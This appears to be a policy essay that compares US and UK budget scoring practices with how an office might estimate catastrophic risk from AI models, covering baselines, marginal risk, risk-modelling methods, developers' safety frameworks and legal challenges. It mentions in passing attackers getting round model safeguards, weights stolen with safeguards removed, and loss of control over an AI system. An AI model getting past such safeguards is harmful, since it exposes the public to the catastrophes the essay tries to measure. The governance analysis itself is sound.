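People still argue about the rules, even though they are written down. In 2017 Congress cut income taxes and set most of the cuts for individuals to end after 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, made those cuts permanent and changed much else. Under section 257, extending a tax cut that was about to end counts as lost revenue. On that basis, CBO (2025) estimated that the law would add $3.394 trillion to deficits over 2025–34, with $4.5 trillion less revenue and $1.1 trillion less spending.

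The Senate used another baseline. That year's budget resolution let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee treat the 2017 tax cuts as if they would continue anyway. CBO (2025) explained in its estimate of 28 June that Congress's tax estimators had worked out the effect of extending 26 of the 2017 provisions. Under this "current policy" baseline, the extension counted as costing nothing. Against the same baseline, the final law would reduce deficits by 366 billion dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). The two CBO figures for the same law over the same ten years differ by 3,760 billion dollars.

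The case for the current-policy baseline is that extending an expiring tax cut would leave most taxpayers' rates unchanged. OMB argues that the statutory baseline does not properly represent the outlook under current policy. Supporters can also point out that the statutory baseline keeps food stamps after their legal expiry date but drops an expiring income tax cut.

The objection is that no score ever includes the cost of the later years. The official score of the 2017 act counted the individual tax cuts only until they expired, which kept the total down. If extending them is then scored as free, a Congress could pass any tax cut for a year or two and renew it at no recorded cost. This seems the better argument. The food stamps rule is in the statute and applies whichever party is in power, whereas the Senate adopted the current-policy baseline for one set of tax cuts in one year.

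OMB's own figure for the law is a saving of 1.4 trillion dollars over 2025–35. In the same report it had to follow the statute for the tally that can set off automatic spending cuts, and there the session's laws add 4.4 trillion, almost all of it from this one. The entries are 5.8 trillion dollars apart. (Congress later reset the tally to zero.)

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers also claimed that the Senate version would cut deficits by 2.1 to 2.3 trillion dollars because the tax cuts would make the economy grow faster. No change of baseline would produce that figure. Whether it is right depends on how people and firms respond to lower taxes, so a critic has to dispute the economics.

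### Federal loans and two mortgage companies

Government loans raise a different problem because they are repaid over decades. To give a loan a single cost, an estimator uses an interest rate, called the discount rate, to convert the future repayments into their value today. A higher rate makes the repayments worth less today.

Suppose the government lends 100 dollars and expects 106 back in a year, after allowing for borrowers who default. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires discounting the repayment at the interest rate on the government's own debt, say 4 per cent. The repayment is worth 106 ÷ 1.04 = 101.92 dollars today, so the loan saves the government 1.92. Fair-value accounting instead uses the rate a private investor would want for taking the same risk, say 8 per cent. The repayment is then worth 106 ÷ 1.08 = 98.15 dollars, so the loan costs the government 1.85.

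CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* applies both methods to 1.9 trillion dollars of new loans and guarantees. Using the same projected payments, it estimates that they will save the government 15.3 billion dollars over their lifetime under the 1990 act's method and cost it 51.9 billion at fair value.

CBO considers the fair-value figure more comprehensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*, supporters of fair value argue that the cost should include market risk because borrowers default most in recessions and taxpayers carry that risk. Two facts favour the statutory method: the Treasury borrows at Treasury rates, and the budget does not charge most other programmes for market risk.

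CBO and the administration also disagree about whose guarantees to count. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy home loans, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. The government has controlled both since 2008, so CBO treats their guarantees, about 1.0 trillion dollars' worth in 2027, as government commitments. The administration's budgets have long treated the two as private companies and recorded only the cash that passes between them and the Treasury. CBO estimates that the guarantees save 12.5 billion dollars under the 1990 act and cost 3.9 billion at fair value. Without them, the 15.3 billion saving on all federal credit falls to 2.8 billion.

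In all three disputes, someone who rejects the official convention can still compute the figure under the other one. In June 2025 Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO about the tax provisions alone. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) estimated that they would add nearly 3.5 trillion dollars to deficits against the January baseline but reduce deficits by 0.3 trillion against the Senate's. The estimator can switch conventions for loans by changing the discount rate, and for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by adding or removing the two companies. CBO and OMB also differ when they use the same baseline. For the tax law, CBO estimated 3.4 trillion dollars and OMB about 4.4 trillion, over one more year. But the choice of baseline changes the figure several times as much.

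### What an AI risk figure leaves unstated

A developer might report a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe from its new model. That number would depend on several choices that a reader could not see from the number alone.

- **Which harms count.** A cyberattack that destroys two billion dollars of property and kills nobody counts under SB 53. Under a rule that counted only deaths, it would not.
- **One model or the whole company.** A developer with ten models, each with a separate one-in-10,000 risk, has a risk of about one in 1,000.
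- **A year or a lifetime.** A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published, so a lifetime may be short or have no end.
- **Total or added risk.** The figure may be the whole chance of an event (absolute risk) or only the marginal risk.
- **Added to what.** The comparison may be with a world without AI, a world with only competitors' models, or the developer's own previous model.
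- **With or without safeguards.** The developer may assume that its filters work, that a skilled attacker gets round them, or that a thief has copied the weights and removed them.
- **How to attribute harm.** An attacker may use a model for one step out of ten. SB 53 asks whether the model would "materially contribute", without a measure of how much help is material.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a few of these choices matter. Suppose everyone agrees on the yearly chance of a particular attack in three situations: 0.8 per cent with the developer's model on the market alongside its rivals', 0.7 per cent with only the rivals' models, and 0.5 per cent with no such AI models.

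| Question | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the attack this year? | none needed | 0.8% |
| How much does this model add to its rivals'? | 0.8 − 0.7 | 0.1 percentage points |
| How much do all the models add together? | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 percentage points |
| How likely is the attack within five years? | 1 − (1 − 0.008)^5 | 3.9% |

The five-year figure assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that the years are independent. The largest figure is 39 times the smallest, and all four are correct. The developer's press office could quote 0.1 percentage points while a campaign group quoted 3.9 per cent, much as the two parties quoted different CBO figures in 2025.

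### Marginal risk and the share that belongs to nobody

A developer has a fair argument for counting marginal risk. In the example, the attack would have a 0.5 per cent chance in a world without AI, and nobody should blame a company for that part. If the question is whether to allow one release, the relevant quantity is how much that release changes the risk.

When several developers use the same argument, their reports can leave out part of the risk. Suppose there are only two developers, with similar models, and that removing either model would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.7 per cent, while removing both would lower it to 0.5 per cent. Each developer truthfully reports that it adds 0.1 percentage points. The reports total 0.2 points, but the two models together add 0.3, so 0.1 points appear in neither report. If the models were perfect substitutes, each developer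 would report zero and the whole 0.3 points would be unreported.

Budget scorers also face this problem, since one part of a bill can change what another part costs. CBO's table for the 2025 tax law has a separate line for interactions among the law's titles, and that line is $3 billion out of $3,394 billion. In the AI example, a third of the added risk would belong on such a line, and an office that scored each model separately would have no place to record it.

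A baseline that includes rivals' models also changes when a rival releases a new one. If a competitor releases a more dangerous model and the chance of catastrophe without the developer's model rises from 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, the developer's marginal risk may fall to zero, even though its model has not changed and the world has become more dangerous. Each company would look safest if it released its model after the others.

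Marginal figures are also sensitive to error, because each is a small difference between two uncertain estimates. If the 0.7 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, then the 0.1 points could be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. A budget office has the same problem in principle, but it estimates the bill and the baseline with the same models, so many of the errors cancel. An AI risk office would likewise need a single risk model that could produce all three numbers.

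For these reasons, an office would do better to publish the three underlying probabilities than any one difference between them. Readers could then calculate whichever difference they thought was right, as they can with the tax bill.

### Two ways of building the estimate

In the example, everyone already agreed on the three chances. An office could get numbers like these from either of the two methods that Jackson and colleagues compare. Members of their own group developed both, which gives Jackson and colleagues an interest in the methods and makes their paper's long list of faults more credible.

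In the scenario-based method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, analysts choose representative scenarios by asking who attacks what, and how. They break each scenario into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the size of the harm. They use historical data to set the values for a world without AI help. Experts then use a model's results on tests of dangerous skills to judge how much its help would raise each value.

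Take two attempts a year and three steps with success rates of 20, 25 and 5 per cent (invented numbers again). The chance of at least one successful attack is close to

2 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent a year.

If the AI model raises the success rate of the first step from 20 to 32 per cent, the result becomes 0.8 per cent. The experts give ranges rather than single values, though, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce an interval for the expected damage in a year. In a related paper, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks. In their models, AI can raise the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, their success at each step and the damage done. They found that AI added risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons in different scenarios.

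The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which boxes stand for variables and arrows show which variables affect which. Each box has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values in the boxes that point to it. One box might be the model's skill at writing malicious code, another its skill at avoiding detection, and a third the quality of the target's defences. When a new test result or incident arrives, the analyst enters it and the probabilities throughout the network change. Jackson's proposal uses the network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

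An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too, but most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think AI is equally likely to leave each step's success rate unchanged or to triple it. Each rate then doubles on average. If the steps are independent, the overall risk rises eightfold on average (2 × 2 × 2). If one underlying skill determines all three, the risk is equally likely to stay the same or rise 27-fold, so it rises fourteenfold on average. An analyst using a network can account for this by drawing the skill as a box with arrows to all three steps.

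A Bayesian network can require a great many probabilities. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

The methods produce different kinds of numbers. Expected damage of 16 million dollars a year could mean a 0.8 per cent chance of a two-billion-dollar attack, or sixteen attacks that cost a million each. Only the first is a catastrophic risk under SB 53's limit of one billion dollars for property damage. An office that received a damage estimate from one developer and a probability of crossing a limit from another could not compare them without the underlying distributions.

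### What the workshop left unsettled

The 22 experts at the workshop did not agree on which type of model suits which type of risk. Jackson and colleagues write that if two groups model the same scenario with different structures, comparing their results is itself a challenge. AI risk differs most clearly from the budget disputes here. CBO can move from one tax baseline to another by adding 3,760 billion dollars, but nobody has a similar adjustment for converting a scenario model's answer into a Bayesian network's, because each structure rests on different assumptions about how an attack unfolds.

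Analysts can model only some of the ways things might go wrong, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, though coverage there is also partial. The participants knew of no equivalent for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control over an AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues try to improve coverage by working systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and they report bands of risk rather than single probabilities.

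The participants also doubted whether more detail would help. A finer model needs more data, and where data are scarce it can give a false sense of accuracy. They had reservations about each source of data:

- Tests of AI models indicate that a skill exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow.
- Incident records are patchy, sources disagree about the damage, and the main trackers of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part.
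- Few people know both AI and, say, weapons biology well enough to give useful estimates, and it is unclear whether good general forecasters can take their place.
- AI models that play the part of experts are cheap, but an office would then be using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems.

The participants were close to agreeing that the field should expect to use several risk models and compare their results, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most useful. That shared ranking would help a developer decide what to fix first. It would be much less help to an office that has to publish a number, or at least a range, that people can compare with a limit.

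### What a legislature could settle

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of open problem. Some come from a lack of scientific consensus, some from a conflict with established risk management, and some from organisations failing to apply what is already agreed. A legislature can do a good deal about the last two kinds, but it cannot create scientific consensus by law.

Most of the choices behind an AI risk figure are matters of definition, and a law could settle them in a few pages. SB 53 already defines the harms. A law could also require developers to report a figure for each model and for the whole company, over one year and over five, with safeguards working and with them removed. It could require them to report total risk and added risk side by side. Some of these rules would be arbitrary, as the ten-year window in budget scoring is.

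A law could also set conventions for values nobody knows, as CBO does when it counts half the effect of a proposed regulation. It might require every developer to assume that one determined attacker in ten gets past the safeguards. Developers' figures would then be comparable, although one in ten might be far off. CBO can replace its 50 per cent when the regulation becomes final. An AI risk office could replace the one in ten only with results from its own tests, and attackers might find new ways around the safeguards after the tests had ended.

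Congress could even choose the method, as it did for loans in 1990. But if everyone had to use the same AI risk model, they would all share its errors, and the workshop's main suggestion was to use several models because nobody knows which is right. A compromise would be to require one standard model for comparisons and let the office publish results from other models alongside it. CBO already does something similar when it publishes fair-value estimates of loan costs alongside the estimates the law requires.

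A legislature can change the rules it makes. The scorekeeping guidelines need the agreement of all four scorers, but in 2025 a budget resolution alone gave the Senate a different baseline for the largest bill of the year. AI developers would have at least as strong a reason to lobby for a baseline that suits them, and the obvious choice would be one made up of rivals' models.

A legislature can order the office to compare every model with a world without AI, but someone still has to find out whether the chance of catastrophe in that world is 0.5 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Economists estimating a tax baseline can study decades of tax returns. The equivalent for AI is data on attacks that people carried out without help from advanced models. Jackson and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to find as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. They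 suggest that the only way to measure the added risk may eventually be to give the AI model to some volunteers and not others, and compare how they do. Researchers can run such a trial for a single step that is safe to attempt in a laboratory, but not for a whole attack.

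## The published figure and what it sets off

An AI risk office that has its evidence and counting rules still has to choose which figure to publish. Uncertain evidence supports a range of figures, but rules triggered by a score usually require a single figure. Fiscal councils publish the middle of the range, which works fairly well for budgets but would work badly for catastrophes.

### Why budget offices publish a middle figure

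CBO gives each bill a point estimate, a specific amount for each year instead of a range. CBO (2018) told the House Budget Committee in testimony that it does this because the budget process relies on specific dollar amounts. For complex bills, CBO projects a range of outcomes and reports the middle, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports* (2020).

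A primer by CBO (2025) covers six common sources of uncertainty: broad wording in the bill, thin data, people's responses, the baseline itself, the number of people eligible, and dependence on a future event. It also shows how analysts still arrive at one amount. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid, and CBO had to revise its enrolment forecast without knowing which states would refuse. It estimated what share of the affected people lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, rather than predicting each state's decision. It then weighed the probabilities and aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes.

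The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) also gives a central forecast, the median, but shows how far the outcome could differ from it. The OBR simulates many futures using economic shocks like past ones and plots the results as a fan chart, a line that widens into shaded bands. In March 2026 its central forecast for government borrowing in 2030–31 was 1.6 per cent of GDP, and the fan chart showed a 60 per cent chance of an outcome between a surplus of 1.2 per cent and a deficit of 4.2 per cent. In one of the OBR's separate scenarios, unemployment peaks at 6.8 per cent, 1.5 points above the central forecast, and borrowing averages 20 billion pounds a year more.

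A middle figure makes sense when errors in either direction do similar damage and the government can correct them. If a benefit costs 4 billion pounds more than forecast, the Treasury borrows a little more and adjusts its plans the next year. If it costs 4 billion less, taxes were slightly higher than they needed to be. When the harm from an error is proportional to its size and the same in either direction, the median gives the lowest expected harm. If an underestimate instead does nineteen times as much harm as an overestimate of the same size, the best figure is the 95th percentile (19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.95), which the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

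Budget errors are not perfectly symmetrical either. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation think tank, told the Treasury Committee in March 2026 that bad surprises are often bigger than good ones. She asked whether Parliament wants to plan fiscal policy on a central forecast or a somewhat cautious one. The difference is large in the OBR's long-run projections, where government debt reaches about 275 per cent of GDP by the 2070s if the economy grows every year, and about 325 per cent if a significant shock hits every nine years.

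### Where budget scorers abandon it

CBO treats programmes differently if they cost the government little or nothing unless something goes wrong. In the 1990s, for example, the US government lent farmers money against their crops at a set rate per bushel, and it lost money if the market price fell below that rate.

In an invented example, the loan rate is 2.00 dollars, the projected price is 2.50, and there is a one-in-four chance that the price falls to 1.80. At the projected price, the programme would cost nothing, even if Congress raised the rate to 2.10. But that increase would raise the expected loss from 5 cents a bushel (0.25 × 0.20) to 7.5 cents (0.25 × 0.30).

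A change like this is a "one-sided bet", because surprises can move its cost in only one direction. *Calling the One-Sided Bet* (Jagger and Hull, 1997) describes how CBO developed probability scoring for such cases during the 1995–96 farm bill debate. The new method showed savings from lower loan rates that the point estimates had missed, and Congress capped the rates for grains and cotton. Congressional staff told CBO that without those savings Congress probably would not have imposed the caps, and might well have raised the rates.

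When spending depends on a trigger, CBO weighs a range of outcomes by their probabilities, according to its *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020). The 2025 primer gives the example of a fund to reimburse communities for cleaning up spills of hazardous materials. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average cost of $230,000, or $18.4 million a year. It expected most spills to cost less than that average and the worst to cost several times more, so an estimate based on a typical spill would have been too low.

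An AI catastrophe is also a one-sided bet, so an AI risk office would do better to copy this method than the standard cost estimate. But CBO had transport records showing how often spills happen, and it warns in its primer that the timing and frequency of trigger events are especially hard to predict without historical data.

### Three figures from the same evidence

Suppose an AI risk office estimates the yearly chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. Its median estimate is 0.1 per cent, and it sees a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is above 3 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) Analysts often describe lopsided uncertainty like this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution is a natural choice when the risk is the product of several uncertain probabilities.

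A bell curve's 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, which gives the spread of the logarithm:

σ = ln(3 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 2.07

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2):

0.1% × e^(2.07² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.85%

The office could therefore defend three headline figures, and a legal limit would treat them differently.

| Headline figure | Value | Below a limit of 0.5%? | Below a limit of 1%? |
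|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Mean | 0.85% | No | Yes |
| 95th percentile | 3% | No | No |

The median is the steadiest of the three. One alarmed expert can barely move it, and a developer would struggle to call it extreme. But it doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it go. If the office raised its 95th percentile from 3 to 30 per cent, the median would still be 0.1 per cent.

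The case for the mean is that it is the overall chance of the event, given what the office knows. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that some route to an attack is a dead end, which would make the risk 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it works, which would make the risk 8 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.89 per cent, although the median is 0.1 per cent. The office can also add up the mean risks of a developer's ten models to get an approximate total for the company, which it cannot do with medians.

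The mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution where the evidence is weakest. In the lognormal example, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the 5 per cent chance that the risk is above 3 per cent. A small part comes from impossible values, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Capping the values at 100 per cent lowers the mean to about 0.80 per cent. If the experts instead put the 95th percentile at 6 per cent, the capped mean doubles to about 1.6 per cent, and testing may never show which percentile estimate was right.

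An upper bound, such as the 95th percentile, is higher when less is known about a model, so the developer has a reason to pay for tests that would lower it. The Federal Reserve's high loss rate for loans with missing data has the same effect. But the choice of percentile is arbitrary (the 99th here is about 12 per cent), and the bound is not the chance of a catastrophe. An office that applied it to everything would block many harmless systems because they were new, and the public would lose any benefits they offered.

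For a decision about irreversible harm, the mean is the best starting point, because expected harm is the probability of the event multiplied by its size. But if a developer could learn more before acting, the upper end of the range matters too. Suppose three months of tests would show whether the attack route in the earlier example works. Releasing the model now carries a 0.89 per cent risk. Waiting, and releasing it only if the route does not work, carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per cent, about a tenth as much. Waiting would delay any release by three months, with a one-in-ten chance that the developer never releases the model in that form. An office that looked only at the median of 0.1 per cent would see little reason to wait.

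An office could publish all three figures, but a legislature would have to say which one its limit applied to before the office scored any model. Otherwise the developer would quote 0.1 per cent and its critics 3 per cent.

### What a budget score sets off

In the United States, some consequences follow from the score almost automatically. Under the statutory pay-as-you-go rule, the President's budget office keeps a running tally of how new laws change the deficit through taxes and benefit programmes. If the tally shows a net cost at the end of a session, the President must order cuts to certain benefit spending. CBO's estimates include a line on whether the rule applies to a bill. *H.R. 542, Elizabeth Dole Home Care Act* (2023) estimates that a bill on home care for veterans would add 27 million dollars to deficits over its first five years but reduce them by 94 million over ten, and notes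 that the pay-as-you-go procedures apply. For the decades after 2033, it gives no point estimate of direct spending and states only that any increase in a ten-year period would be below 2.5 billion dollars, which is what the budget rule tests.

Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Congress first tells committees how much to change spending or revenue, and the bill has to fit those amounts. Senators can also object to provisions that would increase deficits after the period the budget covers, which is one reason Congress made many of the 2017 tax cuts temporary. In 2025, the Senate got around that obstacle through its choice of baseline.

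Legislators can waive these rules. Sixty senators can override most objections, and Congress can exempt a law from the pay-as-you-go tally or reset the tally to zero. The score still affects what goes into bills. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites research by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, who found that congressional drafters routinely change a bill's text to meet a budget goal. One drafter told them that on tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". In 2021 some legislators refused to vote on President Biden's Build Back Better bill until CBO had scored it.

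In Britain the government sets its own fiscal rules and the OBR judges whether its plans meet them. The main rule is that, by a set year, revenue should cover day-to-day spending. The margin by which the forecast meets the rule is called headroom, and Chancellors have often left little. Headroom was 12 billion pounds larger at the November 2025 Budget than in March, but the OBR's estimate of the chance of meeting the rule rose only from 54 to 59 per cent. In the OBR's ten most recent forecasts, expected borrowing four years ahead moved by an average of 21 billion pounds from one forecast to the next, before any new policies.

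Ministers have time to adjust their plans to the margin. Before the March 2026 forecast, the OBR sent the Chancellor its first fiscal forecast on 29 January and a second on 12 February. The Treasury then submitted its policies, received the results, submitted a revised set and made its final decisions on 24 February. The OBR says nobody pressed it to change its conclusions, and it publishes a log of its contacts with ministers, so the bargaining happens over the policies instead of the forecast. Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, argue that the OBR leaves the Treasury preoccupied with what can be scored and favours small, measurable incentives over larger changes whose effects are hard to model.

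Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, told the Treasury Committee that the government raises roughly 1.5 trillion pounds and spends about the same, so an error of 1 per cent in both could add about 30 billion to the deficit. He thought it a mistake to worry about a billion here or there. At the same hearing, Curtice said that the OBR bases its debt interest forecast on ten days of market interest rates. Two weeks after the spring forecast, changes in those rates had already undone its good news. Under new arrangements, the OBR will judge only once a year, at the Budget, whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules.

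An AI risk limit would encourage the same behaviour. If the legal limit were 1 per cent, developers would aim for 0.9, although nobody could measure the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent.

### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

At present, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would trigger very little. Developers' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks they reviewed in 2025 stated how much risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some stated only the severity. xAI named a harm of more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

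A capability threshold can contain numbers without being a probability. One of OpenAI's described a model that could produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Most were vaguer, using terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful.

Capability thresholds have the advantage of being testable. A developer can test a capability before release and an outsider can repeat the test, whereas a probability of catastrophe also depends on attackers, defences and chains of events that nobody can test in advance. But the same capability can become more or less dangerous as the world changes, and ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on tracking such changes, including changes in what attackers can do.

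A numerical limit could give capability thresholds a justification. The invented three-step attack in the previous section, with two attempts a year, had a yearly chance of success of about 0.5 per cent. Suppose that a law allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points. If the model helps only with the first step, it can raise the success rate there from 20 to 24 per cent:

2 × 0.24 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent a year.

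A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it raises success on the first step from 20 to 24 per cent, which a laboratory trial might be able to measure. If the model would raise it to 32 per cent without safeguards, the safeguards must deny that help to at least two attackers in three, because 20 + 12 × ⅓ = 24. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies had shown that its own thresholds and safeguards would together keep the remaining risk within a stated limit.

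Developers often describe the remaining risk in words. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms from "low" to "very high", and Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining the term. In the lognormal example, one reader could use "low" for the median of 0.1 per cent and another for the 95th percentile of 3 per cent. Such wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

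The consequences of crossing a threshold were often vague too. xAI said in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard.

### A scored party that can sue

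Congress asked for CBO's scores and can ignore them. A committee that dislikes a score can rewrite its bill or seek a waiver, so it has no need to sue CBO. British ministers can also disagree with the OBR's forecast, but under a "comply or explain" duty they must tell Parliament why. Merlo and Leung think ministers should use this option more and stop hiding behind the OBR's authority.

A developer cannot waive a law, but if a figure above the limit blocked a release, it could appeal to the regulator and then ask a court to set the decision aside. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or the evidence does not support it, and they can suspend it while the case continues. Regulated firms are willing to challenge a government's risk models, as the banks did when they sued over the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

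The threat of a lawsuit would affect the figure. An office that used the mean would have to defend its judgement about the worst 5 per cent of possibilities, where it has the least evidence, against the developer's lawyers. It would be tempted to choose the median, or numbers it could back with published research. The OBR shows a milder form of this caution with no court involved. Lydia Prieg of the New Economics Foundation told the Treasury Committee that the OBR waits for very high levels of evidence before it changes its model because it has to produce the official forecast.

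Lawsuits would also correct figures that are too high more reliably than figures that are too low. A developer whose model gets too high a figure has the money and motive to sue, but when the figure is too low, the people at risk may never learn there was anything to challenge. A case can also take longer than the model stays in use. If the model is released during the case, the ruling may come too late to matter. If the release is delayed, the developer may lose its market even if it wins.

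One way to reduce this pressure is to keep the score advisory, like CBO's, and have a separate regulator decide how to respond. US courts generally review only agency actions that have legal consequences, so a developer would find it harder to challenge an advisory figure. The figure could still hurt the developer's business, because investors and customers would read it. The OBR takes great care over publication for this reason. In November 2025 an error on its website let people read its forecast before the Chancellor's Budget speech, and its chair resigned five days later.

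A comply-or-explain duty could give an advisory figure more force. A developer that released a model despite a high figure would have to publish its own figure and explain the difference, and the office could reply. That would be reasonable for small risks, but a catastrophe, unlike a bad budget, cannot be reversed. Above some limit the law would have to require permission before release, and the involvement of the courts would then be unavoidable.

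### The objection that numbers look too precise

Critics of CBO have long complained that a single number looks more certain than it is. An article on the economics site VoxEU calls CBO's scores "conventional certitudes", predictions that people generally accept as true whether or not they are. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, argues that the "hard numbers" in CBO's tables hide the assumptions behind them. CBO now says more about uncertainty, and CBO (2026) lists that work among its 2025 activities.

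Publishing a range does not solve the problem by itself. The political economist Ben Clift told the Treasury Committee that the OBR is very clear about uncertainty and publishes fan charts, but that the media pick out one number and the caveats get lost. The danger is greater for AI, where a figure might rest on the guesses of a few experts. A headline of "one in 1,000" would leave out that the same experts saw a 5 per cent chance that the risk was thirty times as high.

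The best reply comes from Stelling and colleagues, who argue that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders find it hard to examine. They add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. If a company raises its limit from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the change is obvious, whereas a move from "low" to "acceptable" might pass unnoticed.

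The number also doesn't have to be more precise than the evidence supports. For the home care bill, CBO reported only that spending in later decades would stay below a certain threshold. An AI risk office could likewise report that the mean risk was below 1 per cent, or between 0.1 and 1 per cent, without choosing between 0.8 and 0.9.

A harder problem is that a published figure draws attention to whatever the office can score, as Merlo and Leung argue happens at the Treasury. Developers could similarly concentrate on cyberattacks, for which there is some data, and neglect dangers that nobody has modelled. All twelve of their frameworks already scored 10 per cent or lower on looking for new kinds of risk. The office could list, next to its figure, the harms it had considered but could not score, so that readers would not assume those harms carried no risk.

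## How fiscal forecasts are checked against outcomes

Each year, CBO and the OBR compare their past forecasts with what their governments collected, spent and borrowed. The fourth premise of the case for an AI risk office, that outcomes correct the scorer, assumes such a check. The check works fairly well for totals such as the deficit, but rarely for the effect of a single bill.

### From forecast to changed model

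The check has five steps:

1. The office publishes a forecast for a given year, assuming that policy stays as it is.
2. After the year ends, the Treasury or the national statisticians record what happened.
3. The office allows for laws passed after the forecast, because it did not try to predict them.
4. It divides the remaining error into causes, such as higher inflation than it expected or a wrong assumption about taxpayers.
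5. It changes its models where the same error looks likely to recur.

The third step depends on another estimate. Nobody records what a new law did to revenue, so CBO adjusts its projection by the effect that it or Congress's tax estimators expected when the law passed. CBO (2026) explains that any mistake in that estimate becomes part of the projection's measured error. Suppose CBO projects revenue of 100, Congress passes a tax cut estimated to cost 10, and revenue turns out to be 85. The adjusted projection is 90, so the measured error is 5, but the comparison can't show whether the original projection was 5 too high or the tax cut cost 15.

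### CBO's record for 2025

For fiscal year 2025, CBO mainly checked its June 2024 projection, because it had used that projection as the baseline for scoring bills that affected 2025.

| Billion dollars | Projection, adjusted for later laws | Outcome | Error | Average error in past years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,900 | 5,235 | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 6,895 | 7,016 | 2% too low | 3% |
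| Deficit | 1,996 | 1,782 | too high by 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

CBO underestimated both revenue and spending, so the errors partly offset each other in its deficit projection. Some parts of the budget are much easier to forecast than others. CBO projected 1,574 billion dollars for Social Security, and the government spent 1,575 billion. It underestimated Medicaid spending by 66 billion, or 10 per cent, because more people enrolled and each cost more than expected. Its January 2025 projection reduced that error to 11 billion. Its projections of corporate income tax revenue have been off by 18 per cent on average, and the one for 2009 was 119 per cent too high.

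Customs duties had the largest percentage error of any major revenue source in CBO's projections for 2025. CBO projected $76 billion, and the government collected $195 billion. Under a long-standing agreement with the Budget Committees, CBO ignores changes in administrative policy until the administration has taken a clear, official and public step. Its January projection therefore used the tariffs in force on 17 January 2025, and the new administration began raising them in February.

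CBO removes the effect of later laws from its errors, but not the effect of later administrative decisions, which can be hard to isolate. If customs duties are left out, the June 2024 projection of the deficit was too high by $95 billion instead of $214 billion, and the January projection was too low by $13 billion instead of too high by $101 billion. This correction is rough because tariffs also affect other taxes, but it suggests that more than half of the June error came from a policy that CBO had not tried to predict.

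An AI risk office would need a similar rule before anything went wrong. Suppose it scored a model with its safeguards in place, the developer loosened them three months later, and someone then used the model to cause harm. The rule would determine whether that counted as an error in the office's score.

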